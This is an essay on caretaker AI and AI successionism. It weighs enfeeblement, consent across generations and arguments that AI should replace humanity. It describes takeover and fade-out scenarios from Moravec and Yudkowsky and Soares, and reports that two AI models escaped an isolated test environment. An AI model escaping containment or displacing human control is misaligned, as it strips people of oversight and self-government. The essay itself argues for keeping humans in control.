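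In a population that renews itself, many people always have most of their lives ahead of them. Our World in Data, using United Nations figures, puts births in 2025 at 132 million, about 360,000 a day, and deaths at 63 million. Births may fall, since the fertility rate has dropped from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. But even half as many births would add 180,000 people a day. A caretaker AI that copied the habits of late-life care would treat all of them as if their active lives were over. It would keep them fed, safe and amused, make their decisions for them, and never expect them to manage alone.

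Caring for an aging parent also involves taking over decisions. A daughter manages her father's bank account because he no longer can, not because she is better with money. If being better at a decision were enough reason to take it over, a superintelligent AI would take over every decision from every healthy adult, and nobody could ever improve enough to get them back.

### Passengers on a cruise ship

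If AI always serves people and takes over more of their work, they could gradually lose both the knowledge and the will to run their own civilization. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this enfeeblement. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* quotes his image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell thinks the remedy must be partly cultural, because people would have to keep valuing ability and independence. A well-designed machine would also sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

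People could become enfeebled without anyone choosing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes people handing over one small task to AI at a time, with each decision making sense on its own. If they let AI plan their finances, careers and relationships, they may lose practical skills and the ability to notice when its advice is wrong. Beyond a certain point the process reinforces itself, because people who can do less have more reason to delegate.

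Losing a skill matters more for a population than for a parent. When a son takes over his father's cooking, the father may forget his recipes, but other people still know how to cook. Suppose a caretaker AI took over all surgery and people stopped training surgeons. If the last class qualified at 30 and retired at 65, no human surgeons would be practicing 35 years later. A few decades after that, nobody alive would have performed an operation. Books and videos would remain, but no experienced person could correct a student's technique.

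People have given up many skills without becoming helpless. Most city dwellers, for example, couldn't grow enough food to live on. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses using AI to improve human thinking, likewise finds nothing wrong with leaving most investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial. It raises more concern about someone who always defers to an AI on serious ethical choices and can only repeat the AI's reasons. Such a person would have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

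City dwellers who can't grow food are also safer than they look, because human farmers could teach them. Enfeeblement becomes dangerous when no human can do a job or judge how well the AI does it. No society has yet been in that position across its whole economy, so nobody knows how quickly people would lose their abilities or how hard they would be to relearn.

### Serving a person's good

Writers imagined enfeebling care long before anyone could build it. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) discusses E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small apartments and a Machine meets their needs. When a woman says she feels unwell, medical equipment drops from the ceiling and treats her. The Machine's society also kills babies who seem likely to become unusually strong, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy there. In Ray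 Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), a house ties the children's shoes and also paints their pictures, although people sometimes hope that machines will take over chores so that everyone can make art. The father removes the picture painter so that his son will learn to paint, but the boy only wants to look, listen and smell.

Christian concludes that good carers accept people as they are, and help them look after each other and eventually need no care. Children as young as 18 months will spontaneously help an adult who is reaching for something or trying to open a door with full hands. A machine that met every need would leave these children with nobody to help. Christian recognizes that dying patients will not become independent, but thinks hospice carers still prepare them for an experience of their own, death. A caretaker of humanity would have no such event to prepare people for.

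Serving someone's good can also mean refusing what they ask for. Engineers can train an AI to work out people's goals by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But an AI that simply adopted a compulsive gambler's apparent goals would help him gamble. Christian suggests four possible grounds for saying no:

- The carer, or the wider community, may have wishes that conflict with the person's, as when a language model declines to help someone build a bomb.
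- The person may be grateful later, as an adult may be glad that her parents limited her candy.
- The person may have a higher purpose that conflicts with the immediate wish, such as the gambler's wish to stop.
- The carer may have an objective idea of what is good for people. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting and liking depend on different systems in the brain, so people can crave things they don't enjoy.

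When parents refuse a child something on any of these grounds, the child can eventually judge whether they were right. A woman of 30 can tell her parents that they were right about the candy and wrong about the piano lessons, and she can ignore their advice from then on. She could also judge how a caretaker AI had treated her at ten. But if it refused her something at 30 for reasons that no human could follow, she would never be able to judge whether it was right. Even her approval would be weak evidence, because the AI would have helped raise her.

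The gambler's own wish to stop is the safest of the four grounds. He could ask the AI to block his bets and, if he changes his mind, to wait a month before lifting the block. The AI would then be following his own instructions when it refused him, and he could still withdraw them. But this works only for people who have thought about what they want, and enfeebled people might have stopped doing so.

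The philosopher B. Scot Rousse replies to both Russell and Christian in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. He thinks the deeper danger is that people would stop caring about anything. They might keep every manual and every legal freedom and still have no project they wanted to pursue.

Rousse calls what people would lose "caring as such", a set of skills that they must practice. They have to stay open to things they didn't plan, such as falling in love, and put vague concerns into words, as women did with the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped them organize against it. They also have to commit without guarantees, and coordinate with others by making requests, keeping promises and repairing broken ones. An AI that always chose the best option, wrote every letter and arranged every meeting would leave people no occasion to practice these skills. Rousse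 therefore wants AI to help people work out what matters to them, whereas present systems mostly give people whatever they want.

This aim suits indefinite care because it has no natural end. As Rousse points out, people who care about something always have more to do. The aim also requires less judgement about what is good for people. An AI could help a woman work out what she wants to say at her brother's funeral without writing the speech or telling her what to feel.

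But she may be exhausted and just want the AI to write it. A refusal would then be paternalistic, but if the AI wrote everyone's speeches, people would lose the practice that Rousse wants to protect. Rousse's account also doesn't settle which projects an AI should support, since even drug cartels care about their work. Rousse adds ethical limits, including reciprocity and non-domination, but these would be hard to satisfy between humans and a far more powerful AI.

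Indefinite care can't avoid paternalism entirely, because children need some. But it could stop treating each person paternalistically at adulthood. The AI would then refuse only requests that endangered others or that the person had asked it to refuse. The grieving woman would get her speech. Some adults would choose to do very little for themselves, and if nearly everyone did, humanity would become enfeebled through free choices. The AI could try to prevent this by making difficult activities more attractive and easier to begin, but it could not guarantee that people would do them.

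### A mother whose child never catches up

In August 2025, Fortune reported Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI needs a "maternal instinct" and that humans should take the part of the baby and stop trying to dominate AI. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* describes a similar talk he gave in Toronto. Hinton sees mothers and babies as an example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. He also expects that only caring AI systems could protect people from dangerous ones.

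At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton explained why an AI's maternal instinct might last. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that makes her get up, because she knows the baby would suffer. Similarly, an AI that could rewrite its own code should not want to remove its concern for people. BetaKit quotes him as calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

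The proposal is more helpful about why an AI might care than about what it should aim for. A baby's cry gets its mother's attention, but she still has to work out what the baby needs, which is usually easy because babies need only a few things. When people in a town disagree about where to build a hospital, they need a way to decide, and getting the AI's attention would not provide one.

A mother who treated her 15-year-old like a newborn would be failing. On one of his slides in Toronto, Hinton said AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which is more than keeping them happy. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes children as autonomous beings who share their parents' values but can change or reject them. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh similarly describes an upbringing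 as something that should stay with the child after the parent is gone, when the child may know more than its mother did. People raised by a superintelligent AI would never reach that point.

Both family models are still useful. In elder care, the parent is already a complete person. A daughter doesn't usually try to improve her mother's character, and she lets her mother make her own decisions for as long as she can. Parents raising children also aim to build their children's abilities and hand over decisions in stages, accepting some minor injuries along the way. A caretaker AI could raise children this way and treat adults as a respectful daughter treats a healthy mother.

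Neither model explains how to live with the gap in ability that would remain between a grown woman and the AI. The situation of parents whose son has a lifelong developmental disability may be closer, since they may not expect him to become fully independent or to die early. They can help him choose a job and a home without choosing for him. But a healthy adult living with AI would lack nothing that a human life requires. She could count as grown up once she could run such a life, even though the AI would always be more capable. Each person's upbringing would then still end, while the AI went on raising new children.

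### A school under each aim

A caretaker AI teaching a ten-year-old girl who hates fractions would let her stop if it cared mainly about her comfort. The AI can do any arithmetic she will ever need, and she would rather play with her friends. She would be happier this year, and she might never be poorer for it. But at 30 she couldn't tell whether the AI's budget for her town added up. If every child stopped, no human could teach fractions to the next generation.

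An AI that cared about a child's development would work out why she was stuck, let her make mistakes, and stop helping once she could continue alone. She might enjoy some afternoons less. The AI wouldn't have to help less overall, and could be a more patient tutor than any human teacher. It might also drop lessons that upset children without teaching them much.

Not everyone would need every skill. If a population of eight billion wanted one human doctor for every thousand people, it would need eight million doctors. If each worked for 35 years, it would have to train about 230,000 a year, or one for every 580 babies born in 2025.

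Finding patients for the trainees would be harder. Suppose trainee surgeons lost ten patients in every 1,000 operations and the AI lost one. Nine more patients would then die for every 1,000 operations the trainees performed. A caretaker that put safety first would stop the training, but one that wanted people to keep the skill could have trainees practice on simulators and then perform minor operations on volunteers. Far fewer patients would die this way, though the trainees might be less ready for an emergency. How much risk is worth taking depends partly on how likely people are to need human surgeons again. Even a constant 1% risk each year that the AI fails would make that likely within a century.

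Suppose a group of adults wanted to settle on Mars, with a 5% chance of dying on the way. An AI that aimed for their comfort would keep them at home and send robots, while one that aimed for their development would help them understand and reduce the danger, then let them go. Rousse warns that an AI that minimizes every risk could train people out of taking meaningful risks. But children born on Mars would live with its dangers without having chosen them.

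### People who never agreed

Even if every adult now alive voted for a caretaker AI, later generations would not have agreed to it. If births stayed at 132 million a year, about 5.3 billion people would be born over the next 40 years, and they would make up roughly half of everyone then alive. By contrast, an old woman who agrees to live in a nursing home decides only for herself and for a few years. Even a generation that wanted only comfort would be choosing for its descendants too, unless it was the last.

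Nobody agrees in advance to the laws of the country they are born in, so a lack of consent can't by itself make the arrangement wrong. But citizens can often change those laws or emigrate. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). People then couldn't dismiss their protector in a moment of anger. Grown children can move out, though, and later generations would need some equivalent of that.

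*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may have both the authority and the physical means to switch off an AI system and still be unable to do without it, so a legal right to leave would not be enough. The paper suggests keeping independent backup systems and human experts, and testing the handover in advance. A region of a million people could practice by running its own farms and hospitals for a year, with the AI ready to step in. A generation that had never learned to do these things could not realistically refuse the AI's help, so what children are taught also determines how much choice they will have as adults.

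People could vote on the arrangement every 25 years, but the default if they failed to agree would matter a great deal. If all care stopped unless voters renewed it, a single political crisis could leave billions without food. If everything continued unless voters ended it, powers that few people still wanted might persist out of habit. A better rule might continue food and medicine automatically but end the AI's authority over human decisions unless voters renewed it. A majority that chose to leave should not be able to end care for everyone else. Families who left would also need a way back, because their children would not have agreed to leave.

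The AI would probably be the most persuasive adviser in any such vote, and the vote would be about its own powers. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that an agreement is binding only if people do the deliberating themselves, so an AI should not produce the agreement for them or persuade them into it. It recommends that AI systems offer several options instead of one, that people remain free not to use the systems, and that designers add steps that make people stop and think. In such a vote, a caretaker might also have to answer factual questions without recommending a result and let people check its answers against independent records.

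Even under these rules, the AI would keep the influence it had gained by educating the voters. If ten generations renewed all its powers without changing anything, the arrangement might be excellent, or people might have lost the habit of questioning it, and no one could tell which from the votes alone. The first generation could at least avoid giving the AI any power that later voters could not take back, though this would reduce the stability that makes very long care possible.

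## Does the comparison support the claim that AI should succeed humanity?

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared humans to aging parents in describing both how machines would care for humanity and how humanity would end. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), he wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that people would benefit for a while from the labour of intelligent machines. Sooner or later, the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, and humans, their aging parents, would quietly fade away.

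Parents die because they age, whether or not their children leave home. Humanity does not age, so in Moravec's story something else has to end it, and he explains what in his later writing.

### Retired from birth

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to surpass people in mind and body within about fifty years. They would take over farming and manufacturing, and people would have to earn a living by serving and amusing each other. But service workers such as hairdressers depend on customers who earn wages in other industries, and robots wouldn't buy their services. Money would accumulate with the owners of robot companies, and in the extreme case warehouses would be full of goods that nobody could pay for.

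Moravec thought voters would solve this through social security. The American system already moves money from workers to retired people, so the government could add taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. If everyone reached 65 and then lived another 20.5 years on average, 24% of a steady population would be pensioners with a retirement age of 65, 53% with a retirement age of 40, and everyone with a retirement age of zero. Moravec admitted the payments could have another name, but he liked "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

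These pensioners would remain in charge. Moravec saw no reason to let robots vote, and thought the main job of human voters would be to protect their own benefits. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in permanent service, because engineers could build robots that enjoyed it. He pointed to worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as natural examples. Every robot company would have laws built into its motives, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction but perhaps covering all of company law. Law-abiding companies would act together against any that went wrong. People could turn themselves into powerful machines, but they would have to give up their vote and their pension and leave Earth with a severance payment.

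The arrangement breaks down in space. High taxes on dangerous facilities would push companies to do their boldest research among the asteroids. If a company on Earth then failed, its space division would carry on alone, with no customers, tax collectors or voters nearby. It would keep redesigning itself, and its built-in laws would lose force as it did so. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview for Wired, Moravec describes the result as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would develop much faster than those on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

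So the retirement ends because machines that no longer obey human laws take over the planet, not because the pensioners grow old. If every space division had stayed under control, the pensions could have continued indefinitely, with new pensioners born as others died.

Moravec cheerfully told Platt that robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. He thought robots were more likely than our biological children to bring us back to life, because they might be able to reconstruct past people in simulations.

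By 2026 Moravec was 77 and spent most of his day in a reclining chair because of myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening illness. He gave a rare interview to Dan Kagan-Kans of New York magazine, which Infobae and Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026) retold. Moravec said that AI was roughly on the schedule he had predicted and that people would have to make way for it. But he had formed his gentle family story when he expected engineers to write every detail of a robot's motives. Modern neural networks develop from data instead, and he took their ability to get around restrictions as a sign that restricting them would not work very well. He also recalled a debate in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accused him of describing the genocide of biological humanity. Moravec replied that no species lasts forever.

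### Losing control and dying out

The writer L Rudolf L distinguishes two views that are easy to confuse in stories like Moravec's. Control successionists think AI, rather than human judgement, should steer the future, whether or not people live on. Experiential successionists favour replacing humanity because they think a universe in which only AI systems had experiences could be good, perhaps better than one with people in it.

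Rudolf finds mild forms of control succession reasonable. For example, AI officials that were provably impossible to corrupt might improve a government, though Rudolf would probably still want a human to check its overall strategy. Rudolf mainly objects to the idea that people should not make the important decisions even about their own lives.

Replacement includes control succession, because no human would be left to decide anything, but control succession can happen without replacement. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a review of Moravec's second book, reports his suggestion that robots might keep people like pets or animals in a nature preserve. Such people would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but powerless. The pensioners in Moravec's 1994 plan are in a better position because they still write the tax laws, even though they have given up work.

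### Giving way to one's children

The argument from generations is the closest to the comparison with elder care:

1. Parents should eventually give way to their children.
2. Advanced AI systems will be humanity's children.
3. Humanity should therefore eventually give way to AI.

*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) recounts that Moravec was promoting the second premise by 1987, when he wrote of machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes a similar remark by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward). Sutton says that we guide and teach our children without treating them as machines to control, and that AI will be no different. Lovely, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, reports that Sutton has also said that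 AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

The problem is in the first premise, where "give way" can mean handing over a role or dying. A father may have good reason to let his daughter run the family shop once she can do it better, but he has no duty to die at that point. Parents eventually die of old age and their children inherit, but the children don't need to cause the death and the parents don't owe it to them. Humanity has no such natural death coming, so there is nothing to inherit if people live on. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity has to argue that humanity should end when it otherwise might not, and nothing in ordinary family life supports that.

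Moravec's 1995 remark has the same weakness. A new generation of children does not mean the extinction of the adults, because the children did nothing to end the adults' lives and the human line continues through the children. If AI replaced humanity, it would have played a part in ending human lives, and the human line would not continue.

Moravec's observation that no species lasts forever doesn't show that AI should succeed humanity. No person lasts forever either, but a murderer can't defend himself by saying that his victim would have died anyway. Moravec also told Platt that sooner or later a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the Sun would bring something "that we cannot deal with". That gives people a reason to build machines that could survive such a disaster, and perhaps to let those machines keep whatever is left afterwards, but it doesn't entitle the machines to take over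 while people are still alive.

AI would also have to share any inheritance with the human children born each year. Most parents leave their children equal shares, so being a child would at best make AI one heir among many. A successionist could reply that AI is the more talented child and would make better use of the whole estate, but that argument relies on AI's worth rather than on its being humanity's child.

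In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher offers a more modest reason to think of AI as our children. Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide such lives. This is a good reason for a dying person to want successors of some kind, but it does not require human successors to die out. People who take comfort in their grandchildren living on would lose that comfort if AI replaced the grandchildren, unless they came to see AI in the same way.

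At a symposium on AI successors in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived (*The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). AI systems learned from text that people wrote, so in a sense the human spirit would live on. But readers don't usually think a novelist should die because her books will outlive her.

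### The worthier successor

Dan Faggella, the market researcher who organised the symposium, does not rest his case on family ties. As TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports, he defines a "worthy successor" as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more moral value. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made a related point in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Together, their views suggest this argument:

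1. The future should belong to whichever beings have the most moral value.
2. Being human does not in itself give anyone more moral value, so favouring humans for being human is an unfair prejudice, like racism.
3. AI systems could come to have more moral value than all of humanity.
4. If they do, the future should belong to them.

Faggella told the symposium that humanity carries a flame of consciousness, which may be the rarest thing in the universe. He asked why we should insist that humans go on carrying it if AI could carry it much further and fill the galaxy with experiences better than any of ours.

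Elder care gives this argument little support. A daughter inherits her mother's house when her mother dies, even if she is a worse person than her mother, and not when she becomes wiser or more capable. If worth decided the matter, parents would have to move out as soon as their children overtook them. An AI successor would not be secure either, since it would have to give way whenever a worthier system appeared, even if that happened every six months. Faggella might welcome that, and a system could keep its place by improving itself. But then people could ask for the same chance to improve. Kulveit thinks we are very far from the limits of how wise humans could become, alone or together, and that a wiser humanity should make any decision about handing over.

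The charge of speciesism is stronger. If an AI can suffer, its suffering matters, and saying "it's only a machine" is no better than saying "it's only an animal". But people who oppose speciesism usually want us to treat more beings well, not to make those with less moral value disappear. Kulveit quotes Faggella's hope for a kind of being "that is above man as man is above rodents", yet few people think being above rodents would justify exterminating them. The first premise, that whoever has the most value should get the whole future, needs a separate defence.

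Successionists also need to say what makes a being valuable, and Rudolf thinks their usual answers fail. Some choose complexity, but random noise is as complex as anything can be by one standard mathematical measure, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Others choose entropy, which is highest when everything has dispersed into a thin gas. Rudolf compares the search for such a formula to a salesman's offer to replace a forest with greener plastic plants and louder birdsong. Someone who loves forests may not be able to list everything the plastic version lacks.

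A reader who found this unfair to successionists described a forest that would be better, with peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms, no mosquitoes, and redwood-sized trees that grew their own handholds. The reply is fair because a successor might improve on us in ways we would recognise. But the reader would not want to replace every forest on Earth with this one, because variety has value too. By that reasoning, a better kind of mind would be a reason to add to humanity rather than replace it.

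A family with a dying father has to settle his affairs this month, but humanity also has no such deadline and can wait until it knows more about which systems feel anything. If there is a 30% chance that the proposed successors feel nothing, replacing people with them now would carry a 30% chance of losing everything of value in our future. Waiting 200 years to find out would use up 0.02% of a future lasting a million years. At an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would have an 18% chance of dying out during that wait. But AI systems could be ready to carry on if that happened, and if they turned out to have experiences, much of what Faggella cares about would survive.

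### Better lives from the same resources

The strongest argument successionists can draw from the lack of a time limit is that caring for humanity forever would permanently keep resources from others. An heir loses little by waiting a few years for a parent's house, but would never get it if the parent never died. Similarly, if other beings could live better lives with the resources humans use, they would lose far more if AI cared for humanity indefinitely than if it did so for a limited time.

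Derek Shiller defends replacement on these grounds. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues roughly as follows:

1. If we can make the world much better for future generations without giving up much ourselves, morality gives us a strong reason to do it.
2. We will probably be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including traits that give them better lives than ours.
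3. Those creatures could use the resources that future humans would otherwise use.
4. We should therefore arrange our own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to them.

This argument concerns who will live in the future and does not require robbing the living. It therefore avoids the most obvious objection to the law of Luggnagg, which strips living Struldbruggs of their property. If people had no more children, nobody would lose a life they already had, though whether that would be acceptable is a separate question. The argument also does not depend on AI being our child, because a stranger who could use the resources better would have the same claim.

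However, most of the gain Shiller wants can come from sharing resources. Suppose artificial creatures get twice as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and total well-being would be 100 units if humans had everything. If humans kept 10% and the creatures had the rest, the total would be 190, a gain of 90. Ending humanity would add only 10 more. If humans kept the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, ending humanity would add only 0.01 units.

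Someone who cares only about the total would still take that last step, since even a tiny improvement could add up to a great deal over a million years. But Shiller's first premise is more moderate. It requires a significant improvement for a comparatively small sacrifice, and the extinction of humanity is a large sacrifice if people care about having descendants. One reader who commented on Rudolf's argument feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AI, so for that reader the sacrifice would be small. Kulveit, however, thinks most people want their children to inherit the future.

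Artificial creatures may not need Earth. In Moravec's own plan, people keep the planet and machines get the rest of the solar system, which has far more material and sunlight. This arrangement would answer most of Shiller's concern if both sides kept to it. Moravec expected the machines to break it, but being able to take Earth wouldn't mean that they should have it.

### Stepping aside by choice

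A successionist can accept that humanity, unlike a parent, has no natural lifespan, and argue that this is a reason for humanity to step aside. A father can keep running the family business for as long as he likes because he will die within a few decades. If he were never going to die, his children would wait forever unless he chose to step down, so he would have a duty to do so. People already step down by choice when they retire. Humanity may have the same duty, since it has no natural lifespan to end its control.

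The astronomer Martin Rees took a similar position on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, in an episode titled "If they're conscious, we should step aside". Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors. In his view, the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more varied future, rather than losing our species.

Retirement is a good model for giving up a position of power. Fixed terms would matter more if judges lived for centuries, and it would be odd to exempt a whole species from all such limits. But a judge who retires gives up only her court. She keeps her life, her house and her vote, and the next judge doesn't get to choose her doctor or decide whether she may have grandchildren. The retirement answer therefore supports control succession at most, and only a form of it that leaves people in charge of their own lives. It doesn't support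 replacement, because people who retire go on living.

Retirement also brings a pension, which ordinarily lasts until death. If humanity retired and new generations kept being born, AI would owe support with no end date. So a successionist who relies on this answer has given AI a reason to provide care indefinitely, and cannot later use the burden of that care as a reason to end it.

Even as an argument for handing over control, the comparison is weaker than it looks. People usually retire because they are tired, their abilities have declined, or younger people need their jobs. Humanity as a whole is not getting tired or losing its abilities. Younger generations do need their turn, but they will include many humans as well as AIs. A retired judge has had her career, whereas a girl born a century after the handover would never have had a part in running anything. Under Moravec's plan, she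 would be a pensioner from birth. Successionists might answer that hardly anyone steers the future today either, since one vote among millions rarely changes an election. But people with little influence alone can still form a party or a union, and a full handover would take that away too.

When a family firm struggles under a new manager, a retired founder who has kept enough shares may come back and dismiss him. Humanity could likewise keep the power to take back decisions it hands to AI, and hand over more only after earlier steps had gone well. That would be close to the mild version Rudolf accepts. A handover that people could not undo would be much harder to justify by comparison with retirement, particularly if it happened before anyone had tested how well AI made those decisions.

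### Preferring one's own kind

Even if a successionist proved that AI would do more good with the future than humans could, Rudolf says, people and their descendants would still be entitled to go on living and holding power. On this view, people may protect themselves and want things simply because they want them, without having to justify their existence to the universe. Rudolf also praises the great moral clarity of Nina Panickssery's argument against successionism. Vox adds that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

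Family life supports the view that favouring one's own can be right, since most people would think less of a daughter who never put her mother ahead of strangers. A successionist who calls it speciesism to favour one's own kind has trouble also appealing to family. The argument from generations is that people should care about AI because it is their child, which is a plea for special treatment. If special treatment is wrong, the plea fails, and if it is allowed, people may extend it to their human children too. Moravec could reply that family is wider than species and includes AI because it learned from us, but that would add AI to the family without removing humans from it.

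Critics of Rudolf point out that if people may keep their part of the universe just because they want it, an AI could use the same permission to take everything because it wants everything. One reader also notes that AI developers want to build powerful AI, so letting everybody follow their own desires might lead to succession anyway. The reply has to be that partiality has limits. The daughter may favour her mother, but she may not rob the neighbours to do it. People may likewise refuse to give up their lives and their say in their own affairs, but that would not entitle them to keep every galaxy or to make AI systems suffer. The same limits would stop an AI from taking what people need to live, though they would not by themselves stop people from losing influence through a long series of fair trades.

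Another reply gives the example of someone in fifty years who knows an AI so compassionate and poetic that she would rather have it as a descendant than have biological children. She would be free to make that choice, but it would apply only to her own family line, and a neighbour who admired the same AI could still want a baby.

### Comfort in the comparison

Kulveit proposes reasons why successionist ideas might spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, and they keep building it. They want to think of themselves as good, and they find it sad that machines may overtake everything they are proud of. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir eases both discomforts, because the builders become proud parents and the loss becomes a normal part of family life. Kulveit lists the idea that AI systems are our children among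 the existing ideas that such a story can draw on.

One commenter objected that Kulveit analyses opponents' minds before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit partly agrees and has similar concerns about the spread of extreme pessimism. The commenter is right that a comforting belief may still be true. Even so, comfort could explain why people accept the family comparison without asking whether humanity, like an aging parent, is due to die. Kulveit also warns against sliding from a modest claim to a bold one. It is hard to deny that some kind of succession might one day be good, but that doesn't mean the kind we would get by carrying on as we are would be good.

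Some people close to AI development support these ideas. Vox reported that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, though attending does not show that they agreed with it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once told the founder of a movement for faster AI development, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed control succession in an essay titled "People must remain in control of the future". They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. The essay says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence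 than give up human control over the future. In a separate discussion, reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman rejected a gradual handover and said companies would have to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports the essay's point that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wanted exactly what its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A devoted caretaker AI could therefore bring about control succession without meaning to. On this view, people should not build a caretaker vastly more capable than themselves until they have a way to stay in charge of it.

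Waiting would be bad for people who are old or ill now. This is a reason to build AI that cures diseases, but not to let AI govern, and it may be possible to do the first without the second.

Moravec would probably expect the limits to fail. Infobae reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment after finding a weakness in the network, which fits his view that neural networks get around restrictions. Even if he is right about what will happen, that would not show that AI should succeed humanity, just as a son who moves into his mother's house because she is too weak to stop him has not inherited it, even if everyone expected him to move in.

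## Would it be acceptable for humanity to fade out under good care?

If people stopped having children, care for humanity would eventually end. The last generation could live long, comfortable lives, and when its last member died, perhaps 120 years later, a caretaker AI would have nobody left to support. It could then take over the Earth much as children take over a dead parent's house. This would be a fade-out, the gradual end of humanity through too few births rather than killing.

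Bounded care of this kind would be easier to sustain. With a 0.1% risk of failure each year, it would have an 89% chance of lasting the full 120 years. Supporting a population that shrank steadily to zero over a century would still cost about two-thirds as much as supporting eight billion people forever, assuming a 3% return, because the early decades account for most of the cost.

### How a last generation might come about

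Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a fade-out as one way an AI's affection could go wrong. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, another page on their book's website, they doubt that an AI would feel toward us as a grown child does, because it lacks the history that led humans to care for their parents. Almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Early humans lived in groups where older people passed on knowledge and minded the children, so families that kept their old people alive did better.

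Even if an AI developed something like a child's love for its parents, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that love to differ from ours. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet most people care far more about things that once went along with having descendants, such as sex and status, than about how many descendants they have. Training an AI to love its parents might similarly give it a concern that only resembles love. The AI might prevent people from reproducing, keep the final generation modestly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration, not a prediction, and expect the real outcome to be stranger and less appealing.

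An AI that did this would wrong the people then alive, even if it never hurt them physically. The UN Population Division cites a 1994 international agreement that couples and individuals have a basic right to decide freely how many children to have and when. Heute's *9 von 10 jungen Erwachsenen wollen Kinder* reports that more than 90% of the young adults in a 2026 UN survey want at least one child. Comfort would not make up for taking that away. The wrong doesn't depend on humanity ending, since a government that secretly sterilised one town would wrong its people in the same way.

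People could also freely choose to fade out, with every couple having one child or none although they could easily have more. Some may do so because they expect technology to replace birth. A European AI researcher recalls a dinner in Silicon Valley at which the host told guests from the AI industry that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their minds to computers instead (Spinney, 2026, *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, first published in the Guardian). The remark is second-hand and shows only that some insiders talk this way.

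Whether humanity would have ended if uploaded minds replaced biological humans depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that the definition is tied to what we value about humans. If we value reasoning and culture, uploaded minds might count as human. But uploading a banker only preserves or copies him. It doesn't create a new person who grows up and sees things differently, so a society of uploads would need some other way to create new people in place of birth.

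A caretaker AI might also see a fade-out coming and do nothing. How bad that would be depends on why births were falling. If the AI knew that a treatable infection was making people infertile and kept quiet, it would be nearly as much to blame as if it had sterilised them. If people simply preferred small families, it would be much less to blame, though they would probably still want to know where the trend was leading.

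### How low fertility is, and how long it might last

The world's population is still growing. Philstar's *UN agency* (2026) reports a UN estimate of 2.2 births per woman worldwide, close to the 2.1 that a population usually needs to replace itself. In its latest projection, from 2024, the UN expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

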